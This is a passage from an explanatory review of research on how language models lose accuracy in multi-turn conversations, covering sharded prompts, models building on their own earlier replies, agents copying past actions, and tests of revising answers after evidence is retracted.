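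Written reasoning did not prevent the drop in performance. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their full performance, compared with an average of 61%. In card sorting, by contrast, reasoning helped a great deal, perhaps because the models got constant feedback, whereas here the simulated user mostly supplied the next fact without comment. Another possible cause, suggested by Laban and colleagues, is that the reasoning models' replies were about a third longer and so had more room for assumptions.

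The amount of text probably doesn't explain the losses, since most of the tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens. A seventh task suggests that the number of turns isn't the main problem either. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents, two sentences per turn, and scored about as well as when they got the whole document at once. In this task, a new pair of sentences doesn't make the earlier translation wrong. The losses seem to require a task in which new information changes work the model has already done, as the melting snowballs change the earlier answer.

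### Aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs per instruction allowed Laban and colleagues to look at more than the average. For one model and one instruction, with scores S₁ to S₁₀, they define:

average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs. Unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. The researchers then average each measure over all the instructions.

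Suppose a model given full prompts solves nine of ten instructions every time and never solves the tenth. Its average is 90, with A = 90 and U = 0. In sharded conversations, its average falls to 60. If it now solves six instructions every time and the other four never, then A = 60 and U = 0, so only its aptitude has fallen. The average would also be 60 if it solved each of nine instructions in six or seven of ten runs, but then A = 90 and U = 90, and the drop would come entirely from lower reliability.

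The real results were closer to the second case. Between full prompts and sharded conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. GPT-4.1's 90th percentile score fell from 82 to 71, while its 10th percentile score fell from 68 to 24. Better models were more reliable than weaker ones with a single prompt, but all models were about equally unreliable in sharded conversations.

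These measures exaggerate the contrast on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. If a model solves an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs, its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th percentile is 0. Two successes therefore give the same aptitude as eight, and a drop from ten successes to two counts entirely as unreliability. The results show that a model can often still solve a sharded problem in some runs, but not that it usually comes close.

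Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word, hardly helped in sharded conversations. With full prompts, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at zero. Even at zero, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a word, and Laban and colleagues think that such a change in an early turn can alter the rest of the conversation. The remaining unreliability is what one would expect if models build on whatever they wrote first, although the simulated user's messages could also vary between runs.

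Two turns were enough to produce the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Laban and colleagues tested both models on 31 instructions of eight shards each, merging the shards to make versions with one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The researchers' conclusion that any underspecified conversation of two or more turns causes the problem is too broad. In the paper's 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they note that these instructions were more complex than average, so even half of one contains a lot of detail. Performance on simpler requests might decline more gradually.

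### Four patterns in the transcripts

In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total number of calories in some pastries but had not yet described them. In its first reply, the model invented four kinds of pastry that had nothing to do with the problem. It interpreted the user's later facts correctly but also kept updating the details it had invented. In the end it gave the calories for only the mini blueberry muffins, about half of the calculation. Laban and colleagues found four such patterns across all the conversations.

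Models often answered too early. Timing could be compared only in programming and mathematics, because on the other tasks models usually tried to answer from the first turn. Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This correlation is across different problems, so it may not be causal. For example, a problem whose opening message is obviously missing a number may delay the answer and also be easier to solve. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) provides some support for a causal link, reporting that training models to hold back when information is missing raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1%.

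Models also relied too much on their earlier attempts. On most tasks, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the full prompt, but attempts tended to get longer each time, and final ones were 20% to 300% longer. Laban and colleagues call this answer bloat and suggest that the model adds each new requirement without removing its earlier assumptions. The best evidence comes from fully correct answers. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 for full prompts, and correct database queries averaged 129, compared with 113. If models mainly solved the easier problems in sharded conversations, one would expect those answers to be shorter. The extra length looks like leftover material, although nobody checked how much of it came from discarded assumptions.

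The third pattern is neglect of the middle turns. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each turn, and the model's citations show which ones it used. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to those from the first, and only 8% each to those from the second and third. An equal split would give about 12% per turn, so the first documents got roughly an equal share and the newest got much more. This is hard to describe as clinging to early information, and it suggests that forgetting or overlooking earlier messages also contributes to the losses.

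Finally, longer replies were associated with lower scores. The researchers compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. On programming, runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and runs with the longest scored 42.5. Four other tasks showed the same trend, but on tool commands the runs with the shortest replies scored lowest. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies may contain more assumptions. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, failure could also lead to longer replies, because a right answer ends the conversation and failed runs therefore include more of the late, long attempts.

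### Newer models

Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, gave the paper one of the conference's two top awards. They discussed concerns that the models it tested were dated, but judged that its conclusions still applied to the best current models.

In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The overall improvement may be about 3 percentage points instead of 6, because the two figures may use different baselines. The original 39% was measured against the full prompt, whereas The Decoder describes the loss as the difference between the sharded and concatenated conditions. Measured against the concatenated prompt,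 the original loss is about 36% (1 − 0.61 / 0.951).

The choice of baseline can matter even more. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests systems that retrieve documents before they answer, using 750 questions that require several pieces of information. For some of these systems, much of the loss in performance already appears when all the clues arrive in a single message. Using the full question as the baseline would wrongly attribute that loss to the conversation.

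*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) finds smaller but still substantial drops from full to sharded prompts in five models, including 13.7 percentage points for Luna, the smallest drop, 16.4 for Grok, and 22.4 for Qwen, the largest. The models that scored highest with full prompts did not always lose the least. Because these drops are in percentage points, they are not comparable with the 33%. They are also not directly comparable with the original experiment's results. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points here but about 31 in the original experiment on the same five kinds of task, so differences in design must account for part of any change.

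### Whether early guesses are a mistake

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that performance falls but dispute the explanation. They argue that an early guess is a sensible response to an incomplete request. Training rewards models for being helpful and often penalises evasive answers, and users generally prefer a provisional answer to a series of questions.

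They attribute the problem to a simulated user that responds to a wrong guess by only supplying the next fact. A real person who asked about calories and got a description of four irrelevant pastries would probably object. Without an objection, the model may treat its guess as accepted and build on it. It then answers a question the user never asked, although it could have answered the right one.

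Liu and colleagues express this as a sum over the things the user might want:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The first factor is how well the model does a task it has understood, and the second is how well it works out what the user wants. For example, a model that solves 95% of the problems it understands, but understands only 60%, will solve about 57% of all problems (ignoring lucky answers). Liu and colleagues claim that sharded conversations mainly reduce the second factor.

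To test this, Liu and colleagues had a language model, which they call the Mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request. The tested model saw only the rewritten request. The Mediator followed a short list of rules that another model had written after comparing failed conversations with successful single prompts. This comparison used five examples from each task, which Liu and colleagues then left out of the test. One rule was to collect the facts the user had given and ignore the assistant's replies. The table shows average scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

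| Model | Full | Sharded | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(GPT-5.2's four scores with full prompts actually average 91.1, slightly below the 92.7 in the paper.)

Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss for every model. In the sharded results, GPT-5.2 lost nearly half of its performance, a larger share than the much older GPT-4o-mini, so newer models do not always do better on this test. Liu and colleagues had put the shards in a logical order, so a confusing sequence of facts is unlikely to have caused the losses.

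The experiment does not establish that misunderstood intent is the cause, because rewriting both clarifies what the user wants and removes the model's earlier replies from the context. If models fail because they copy or build on their own wrong answers, removing those answers should help even if the model had understood the user. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, perhaps because it carried over the model's own assumptions, but Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

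Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training cannot solve the problem, since the necessary information is not in the conversation. That is true after the first message, but by the last turn of a sharded conversation the user has normally supplied every fact. The concatenated condition shows that those facts are sufficient for most problems. The Mediator is further evidence, since it is also a language model and recovers much of the intended request from the same conversation with the help of a few general rules. Liu and colleagues also cite a nearly constant 60% drop in performance across models, but that figure appears to be the share of performance that models kept in the original experiment, not the share they lost.

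Their objection is stronger for some errors than for others. When the model invents four pastries and the user never mentions them again, it is unclear whether the user accepts them. In the snowball problem, however, the user states that snowballs melt, so a model that still answers 3 hours has failed to use a fact it was given.

An early guess may still be reasonable if the assistant revises it when the user adds information. A good assistant could answer 3 hours, say that this assumes no losses, and recalculate when the user mentions melting. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average score on four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its programming score rose by about 7 points, but its score on tool commands fell by 6.

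Neither research team gave the sharded problems to people, so there is no human result to compare with these losses. People might avoid some of the wrong guesses, because they ask more questions. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions. The models' errors resemble those of readers in studies of corrected news reports, who keep using an early false cause after the experimenters withdraw it. In a sharded conversation, however, the model supplies the assumption itself, and usually nobody withdraws it. Because the assumption never had any evidence behind it, there is less reason to keep it than there was for the readers to trust the first report.

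### What should happen when the user objects

The two explanations predict different results once the user objects. Suppose the model has answered "3 hours" and the user replies, "No, that's wrong, because 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes." If the user's earlier silence had misled the model, this correction should bring its performance almost to the level it reaches with the concatenated prompt. If the model relies too heavily on text it has already written, part of the loss should remain until someone removes the earlier replies, because the old calculation is still in the context.

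The main sharded experiment cannot distinguish between these predictions, since the simulated user objected only occasionally and Liu and colleagues included no condition in which it did so regularly. The limited evidence favours a mixture. GPT-4o improved when a final message said that its answers were wrong and repeated every requirement, but it still did worse than with the concatenated prompt. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise something with matched single-message versions, and finds losses that can persist or deepen as the dialogue continues, so a lack of objections from the user cannot be the whole explanation.

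## How a model's earlier replies shape its later ones

The rewriting experiment by Liu and colleagues could not separate the benefit of a clearer request from the benefit of removing the model's earlier replies. Several other experiments from 2026 separate the two better, mostly by changing only the replies.

### Adding facts and correcting them

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term contextual inertia for a model's adherence to earlier reasoning that new information has made partly or wholly wrong. In one example, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and supplies the facts one at a time. Before the user gives a price, the model assumes, without being told, that insurance covers 80% of the cost. When the user then says that a session costs $125 an hour, the model correctly calculates 24 × $125 = $3,000 but subtracts the assumed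 insurance payment and answers $600.

Chen and colleagues studied two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds facts over several turns, as in the sharded tests. In the other, the user states the whole problem at once with false numbers and then corrects them one by one. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the user added facts and by about 10% when the user corrected the false numbers, compared with a new conversation that gave all the correct facts in a single message.

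The models lost accuracy here even though the user corrected every false number, so users' failure to object cannot be the whole explanation. It may be part of the explanation, since the loss was only about half as large. But the loss may also have been smaller because the models saw the whole problem in the first message. A model that does so can find the right method immediately, which makes later corrections easier to apply.

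Conversations that combined adding facts with correcting them were harder than either kind alone. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, solved 77% of the mathematics problems when the user added facts and 81% when the user corrected them. It solved only 57% when the user first gave false facts one at a time and then corrected them all.

Chen and colleagues also let the models try each problem eight times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The losses then shrank to less than 7% for added facts and about 2% for corrections. They rightly take this as evidence that the models can still solve the problems, but the measure is very lenient. A model with a 65% chance of solving each problem would almost always succeed at least once in eight attempts.

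### Similar replies and inherited errors

Chen and colleagues measured inertia by having GPT-4o rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely the reasoning in the final reply resembled the reasoning in the reply before it. Most final replies strongly resembled the previous one, and the ratings were distributed almost identically for right and wrong final answers. They conclude that models follow their earlier reasoning whether or not it is sound.

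High similarity is sometimes what the user needs, though. A rating of 4 includes replies that keep the same logic and change only the numbers. Chen and colleagues created the false versions of the problems by telling GPT-4o to change only the digits and leave the wording and logic alone. The ideal response to a correction therefore reuses the old method with the new numbers, which would count as strong inertia.

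Another problem is that the labels "good" and "bad" describe the final answer, not the earlier replies. In the ratings, right and wrong final answers resemble the previous reply about equally, so the degree of resemblance cannot explain why some conversations fail. If earlier replies are responsible, the difference must lie in their content.

In a second, more direct analysis, GPT-4o read conversations that had ended in a wrong answer and chose one of three causes: an earlier reply that seemed correct but misled the model, an earlier error that the model carried forward, or a new mistake in the final turn. It attributed roughly 70% to 90% of the errors to one of the first two. Chen and colleagues used only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when one message contained all the information, so a lack of ability probably explains few of these failures. The first two causes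 also accounted for more than 70% of the errors by two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning model o3.

GPT-4o produced both the similarity ratings and the judgements about what caused errors. Chen and colleagues repeated the similarity ratings with Gemini 2.5 Pro and got much the same result, but report no such check for the judgements about causes. Hindsight could also bias those judgements. When facts arrive gradually, most early replies contain a guess or an incomplete calculation, so a judge looking for an earlier flaw will usually find one, whether or not it affected the final answer. A better way to establish the cause is to change the earlier replies and see whether the final answer changes.

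### Conversations with less history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, first released in February and later revised, varied the history of 350 real conversations from public logs. Four models, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message after the first under five conditions:

- the full conversation
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder for each earlier reply
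- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply
- only the latest exchange and the current message
- only the current message

GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one written from the full conversation. Huang and colleagues counted small deficits as comparable quality. Replies written from summaries were comparable for three of the four models, as were replies written from the latest exchange alone. Replies written with placeholders were comparable for only one model, and replies written from the current message alone were comparable for none.

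The paper's title is a little misleading because the earlier replies in the main test came from the logs, so the models were mostly reading what other models had written. In a further test, where each model saw its own earlier replies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b did better with placeholders, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full replies.

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for the spread of errors or outdated content from earlier replies into later ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had written code to plot a user's data with UMAP, a method that turns complex data into a flat map on which similar items form clusters. The user then asked for t-SNE, another method with the same purpose. GPT-5.2 rewrote the code but kept the UMAP version's setting for measuring distance, which according to Huang and colleagues is incompatible with the t-SNE software.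 When a placeholder replaced the earlier code, GPT-5.2 left the setting out. Keeping the setting was understandable, because the user's data had not changed and a comment in the code described the setting as suitable for such data, but a setting that suits the data does not necessarily suit a new method.

An earlier reply can also cause an error when the model doesn't hold on to that reply. In another example, GPT-5.2 had to work out how much tea there was at the start of a party. Ten quarts were left and four students had drunk 1.5 quarts each, so it correctly answered 16 quarts, or 4 gallons. The user then added that 16 other students had drunk 2 quarts each. GPT-5.2 counted only the new group and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. With placeholders, it added both groups correctly. The model dropped a fact it should have kept, so context pollution covers more than contextual inertia.

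### Neutral replies of the same length

Removing replies also shortens the context, and models can do worse with longer text whatever it contains, so Huang and colleagues ran a control that kept the length the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 had flagged context pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. The researchers took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories: following an earlier task instead of the new instruction, reusing unsuitable code, and repeating a false fact. They replaced all the earlier replies in those conversations with unrelated Wikipedia passages or code of equal length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The number of flagged replies fell from 96 to 0.

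This is good evidence that length alone does not produce these particular errors. But the definition almost guarantees a result of zero, because a reply counts as polluted only if it takes something harmful from an earlier reply, and a Wikipedia passage contains no UMAP setting to carry over. The new replies could have contained other mistakes that this test did not count.

The researchers also retested only replies that Claude Haiku had already flagged. Some of these would probably have lost their flag if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, since both its replies and the judge's decisions vary. GPT-5.2 also sometimes identified the replacement text as nonsense, and in one case apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text". This text may therefore have been easier to ignore than a plausible reply.

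In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of definition by measuring accuracy. They tested Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning, on 103 school mathematics problems split into pieces. They replaced every model reply before the last with phrases such as "Received" and "Noted", repeated to match the original length exactly. They kept the user's messages and their order the same.

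| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problem in one message | 90.2% |
| All the pieces in one message | 87.4% |
| Pieces over several turns, with neutral replies | 80.6% |
| Pieces over several turns, with the model's own replies | 65.9% |

Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered performance by 21.5 percentage points, and the neutral replies recovered 14.7 of them, or about two thirds, so the content of the model's own replies caused most of the loss. The other 6.8 points could come from the longer text, the division into turns or the strange acknowledgements. The result covers only one fairly small model on one kind of task, but it is the clearest answer so far to whether the loss comes from the model's replies or from the length of the conversation.

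Lin and colleagues also tested which parts of the replies mattered. In 537 conversations, they hid only the passages where the model had committed to a guess or an early answer. In the 324 conversations where the model had rated its earlier wrong answer at least as likely as the right one, hiding these passages moved its preference substantially toward the right answer. It made almost no difference in the other 213, where the model already preferred the right answer.

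### When a model needs its earlier replies

Many user messages make no sense without the reply they refer to. One user in the logs asked for references, then wrote that the second one was not working. A model given only a placeholder in place of its reply cannot identify that reference. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that needed no history. The rest were follow-ups, and omitting the model's earlier replies made its answers to them worse. GPT-5 chose the answer written without earlier replies in about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and about 30% for GPT-5.2.

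Some follow-ups were specific enough to answer without the earlier reply. If a user asks for the same program in Python instead of Java, a model can write it from the original request. This explains why leaving out the model's earlier replies did not cause more failures.

Omitting a model's earlier replies does much more harm when they contain the only record of what it has done. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested omission on customer-service tasks in which models use software tools to look things up and take actions. Every model scored 0% without the earlier assistant messages. In this benchmark, those messages also held the tool results, so the models had no record of what they had already found or tried.

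Omission removed the model's earlier reasoning and the facts together, so the 0% does not show that the reasoning was valuable. An experiment that kept the tool results and deleted only the model's commentary could separate the two. The result does show that removing a model's earlier replies does not always help, as it did in the sharded tests. Sharded problems favour omission because the user's messages contain everything needed for the answer.

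### A wrong answer planted as the model's own

Lin and colleagues, like Tsui, planted the mistakes themselves. They gave Qwen3-8B a complete mathematics problem, followed by an assistant message which said that the calculation had been checked and gave a wrong answer, usually the right number plus one. The user then asked for the final answer. Accuracy fell from 90.2% without the planted message to 33.0% with it.

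When Lin and colleagues put the same wrong number in the user's message as a hint, accuracy fell only to 63.1%. They warn against concluding that the model gives more weight to its own statements than to the user's, because the two versions differ in more than the speaker. The hint came with an instruction to use the number if it was at all consistent with the problem, which encourages checking it. The planted solution was a separate message, and the request that followed could be read as asking the model to repeat the answer.

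Tsui's experiments had a similar weakness, since the model could stop after the planted error. Stopping early can't explain this result, because Qwen3-8B had to start a new reply after a message from the user, and it still usually got the answer wrong. A fairer comparison would keep the sentence and its position the same and change only the label that says who wrote it. It should also include planted right answers. A model that repeats every earlier answer would do very well with those, and the difference between its scores with right and wrong planted answers would measure how much it checks them.

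A model can also be misled by replies in a conversation that it only reads. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a system in which a separate model call, the analyser, reads a conversation and lists what the user wants. The assistant then uses that list to answer. When the analyser could see the assistant's replies, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no analyser. Instructing the analyser to rely only on what the user had said did not solve the problem. The analyser had given no earlier answer, so a tendency to stick to its own position cannot explain the result. More likely, a confident interpretation in the text affects any model that reads it.

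### Imitation in agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task, such as moving through a maze or using a website, in a series of steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Its context fills up with its own past actions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied how agents use this history by looking at attention, the numerical weights a language model gives at each step to the earlier words in its context. These weights control how much information the model takes from each word.

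Wan and colleagues found that as a model wrote each word of a reply, it gave extra attention to words at about the same position in its earlier replies. When writing the tenth word, for instance, it attended heavily to the words around the tenth position of each previous reply. On a grid with the new reply along one side and an old reply along the other, the high attention weights form a diagonal line. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the user's messages (here, mostly reports from the environment) stayed fairly stable.

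This resembles the way models learn from examples in a prompt. Earlier research identified parts of language models, called induction heads, that find a previous occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. After "right, left, right", an induction head favours "left". Copying works well when a person has chosen good examples, but an agent's earlier actions also look like examples, and nobody has checked whether they were good.

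As Wan and colleagues state, the attention pattern does not prove that copying causes bad decisions. Agents often write every reply in the same format, such as a short thought followed by an action, so words at the same position serve the same function. A model could attend to those words to get the format right while choosing its action independently. A large attention weight also shows where the model takes information from, but not how much that information changes the output. Training that weakened the diagonal pattern improved scores, but it may also have changed other behaviour. A more direct test would be to block only these connections, much as Owusu and colleagues did when they traced anchoring.

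Wan and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on the history itself. They started agents from the same position in a maze, with the same goal, but planted one of two sets of earlier moves in each agent's history. The good history was left, left, up, up, which led straight toward the current position. The bad one was right, left, right, left, which wasted four moves. Each agent then had 60 steps to reach the goal. Over 64 attempts, agents with the bad history did far worse.

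The effect lasted even when the agent could see only its six most recent turns, so that the planted moves soon disappeared from its context. With the bad history, these agents scored 3.1, compared with 32.8 for agents whose context the researchers cleared almost completely at intervals. The agent had probably copied the loop before the planted moves disappeared, and its own copies in the recent turns then served as new examples.

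Since the starting position and the goal were the same, the planted history must have caused the difference between the two groups. But the experiment has no group with a neutral history, so it cannot show how much the bad moves hurt and how much the good ones helped. It also tests the influence of earlier actions without isolating the role of diagonal attention.

### How this compares with a human mental set

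The agents in the maze behaved much like Luchins's students. Both repeated a pattern they had learned during the experiment rather than earlier, even though a better option was available. Greenberg and colleagues also found the effect in people solving mazes made of letters.

However, people in those experiments had practised a method that worked, whereas the agent in the bad history made no progress by repeating its loop. In ACT-R, the choice of a method depends partly on its past success, so we would not expect four useless moves to create a strong habit. We would expect one if the model were copying from examples.

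The students also responded to failure. Most of the students Crooks and McNeil tested found the short method once the long one stopped working, unless they had done forty practice problems first. The maze agents received a report after every move, from which they could have seen that they were going in circles, but most of those with the bad history and a six-turn memory still did not reach the goal. Nobody has given people the same maze with the same planted moves, so the size of the difference between people and agents is unknown.

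A mental set is also more abstract than word-for-word copying. A student who has learned the long formula applies it to jars of new sizes. The replies that GPT-4o rated as similar often did something comparable, since they could keep the logic and change the numbers. The diagonal attention pattern fits more literal imitation, in which a new reply follows the wording and layout of an old one. Models may well do both, and the water-jar test with shuffled labels would help tell them apart.

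The planted mathematics answer is closer to anchoring than to a mental set, because the model had no prior practice and saw only one wrong result. Unlike a typical anchor, though, the number was presented as a finished answer to the same question. The planted answer also does not test belief perseverance, because nobody told the model that the earlier calculation was wrong.

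## What models do when the evidence for a conclusion is withdrawn

A test of belief perseverance must withdraw the evidence for a conclusion, which the experiments with planted answers did not do. It also needs cases where the model should keep its answer, because otherwise a model can pass by changing its answer every time. Early tests lacked one or the other. Belief-R (2024) tested whether models kept or revised a conclusion when given new premises, but it never withdrew any. ReviseQA (2025) and DeltaLogic (2026) withdrew premises, but only in ways that changed the right answer.

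Park, Lim and Choi (2026) included both kinds of case in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* Their experiment is the closest so far to a test of belief perseverance in language models, and its main result is nearly the opposite of what the human studies suggest.

### A candidate who loses priority

In the simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement "B has priority" and repeats the question. Nobody has priority now, but B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In the matched version, A and B swap scores, so the same retraction makes A the right answer.

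Park and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all of the models' first answers were right. After evidence was retracted, their average accuracy was 46.7% when the answer should stay the same and 93.1% when it should change. When the models wrote a short explanation before the second answer, the averages were 74.5% and 91.8%.

| Model | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
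|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 87.5% | 13.4% | 99.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.2% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
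| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |

The 93.1% may not reflect good revision, because a model could score that high without reconsidering anything. A model that dropped B after any retraction and picked the better of the other two candidates would be right every time the answer should change and wrong every time it should stay. OLMo-3-7B behaved almost exactly like this when it answered directly. A model with simple perseverance would repeat B, scoring 100% when the answer should stay and 0% when it should change. The averages are much closer to the first pattern. These models often dropped an answer that still had support, unlike the students in the firefighter study, who kept a belief that had lost its support.

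The models' written explanations suggest how this happens. In one problem, S had priority and the highest score, 837, while X had 774. After the user withdrew S's priority, the two larger Gemma models wrote that X had the highest score, 774. They stated the rule correctly but left S out of the comparison, as though the user had withdrawn S itself. Park and colleagues picked this problem because many models got it wrong, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

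The models may also have treated the repeated question as a hint that their answer should change, since people rarely ask the same thing twice if they expect the same answer, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Telling five of the models to judge by the remaining evidence, and to change their answer only if that evidence required it, raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on cases where the answer should have stayed the same. General requests to be careful raised it by 7.0 points. If misinterpreting the repeated question were the only problem, the explicit instructions should have helped more.

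The models differed widely around these averages. Qwen3-32B did almost perfectly on both kinds of case without any reasoning, so a model can do this task. Size explains only part of the variation, because Llama-3.1-8B did far better than Qwen3-14B when both answered directly. Gemma-3-4B is the only model that might have shown belief perseverance. With reasoning, it was right on 97.5% of the cases where the answer should stay the same and only 43.2% of those where it should change, although some of its wrong answers could have been the third candidate. The experiment included no large commercial models, so it doesn't show how the strongest current systems behave.

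### Stories and logic problems

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing sets of problems. One of them, bAbI, consists of short stories that test whether a program can keep track of where people are. For example, if Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden, she is in the garden. The correct answer changes to the kitchen if the user withdraws the report about the garden, but stays the same if the user instead withdraws the report about the kitchen.

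The other two sets test logic. In a ProofWriter problem, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. It follows that Anne is quiet, even if the user withdraws the fact that she is blue. If the user withdraws both facts about her, the right answer is "unknown". FOLIO problems work similarly, but the withdrawn premise may be irrelevant to the conclusion. In one example, the premises imply that Milo the cat is an animal, and the user then withdraws the statement that Anna is a teacher.

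| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (stories) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On bAbI, direct answers were less accurate on average when the answer should change than when it should stay the same, as one would expect from perseverance. The difference was large for some models, such as Qwen3-14B, which was right on 88.8% of the cases that should stay the same and 56.2% of those that should change. But the two larger Gemma models and Qwen3-32B did better on the cases that should change, and short reasoning removed the average difference. The wrong answers also weren't necessarily the old ones, because the instructions allowed "unknown".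 A model that treated the whole story as unreliable after the retraction would be marked wrong even though it hadn't kept the old answer.

The FOLIO results look like those from the selection task, but they can mislead because whenever a FOLIO or ProofWriter answer should change, the right answer is "unknown". A model that gave this answer after every retraction would get all of these cases right. So would a model that wrongly answered "unknown" at the start and kept that answer, which helps to explain why accuracy was higher on the FOLIO cases that should change than on the first answers.

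These "unknown" cases still come closest to the definition of belief perseverance, because nothing supports the old conclusion any longer. On ProofWriter, the harder of the two, direct answers were wrong in more than half of the cases. The models did even worse when the old conclusion still followed, where they should have done well if they had mostly kept their old conclusions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.0% on its first answers to 22.0% when the answer should stay the same and 20.4% when it should change.

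Another error could explain at least some of this. Instead of holding on to a conclusion, a model may treat a retraction as evidence for the opposite. One problem gives the facts that a bald eagle is blue and that it is big, and a rule that if it is big then it is blue. When the user withdrew both the rule and the fact that the eagle is blue, the right answer was "unknown". Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could not be derived, but then answered "false". When the rule remained, the eagle was still provably blue, but all five models shown got the answer wrong even with reasoning. Park and colleagues selected this example, too, for its many errors.

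### Whether the earlier answer causes the errors

Park and colleagues tested whether the first answer influenced the second by blocking nine of the models from attending directly to their earlier answer. They applied the block at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its new reply. On the selection task, this raised average accuracy by 0.9 points when the answer should stay the same and lowered it by 1.1 points when it should change. Blocking attention to the original evidence, rather than to the earlier answer, lowered accuracy by 12.3 points when the answer should stay the same.

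On average, hiding the earlier answer made little difference on this task, but large changes in individual models partly cancelled out. In cases where the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-4B rose from 29.2% to 51.4% and Gemma-3-4B fell from 61.7% to 43.8%. Park and colleagues caution that the blocked and unblocked runs used different software and separately generated first answers.

On bAbI, blocking the earlier answer lowered accuracy by 16.4 points when the answer should have changed. This counts against perseverance as an explanation, because if the models had been sticking to the earlier answer, blocking it should have raised accuracy.

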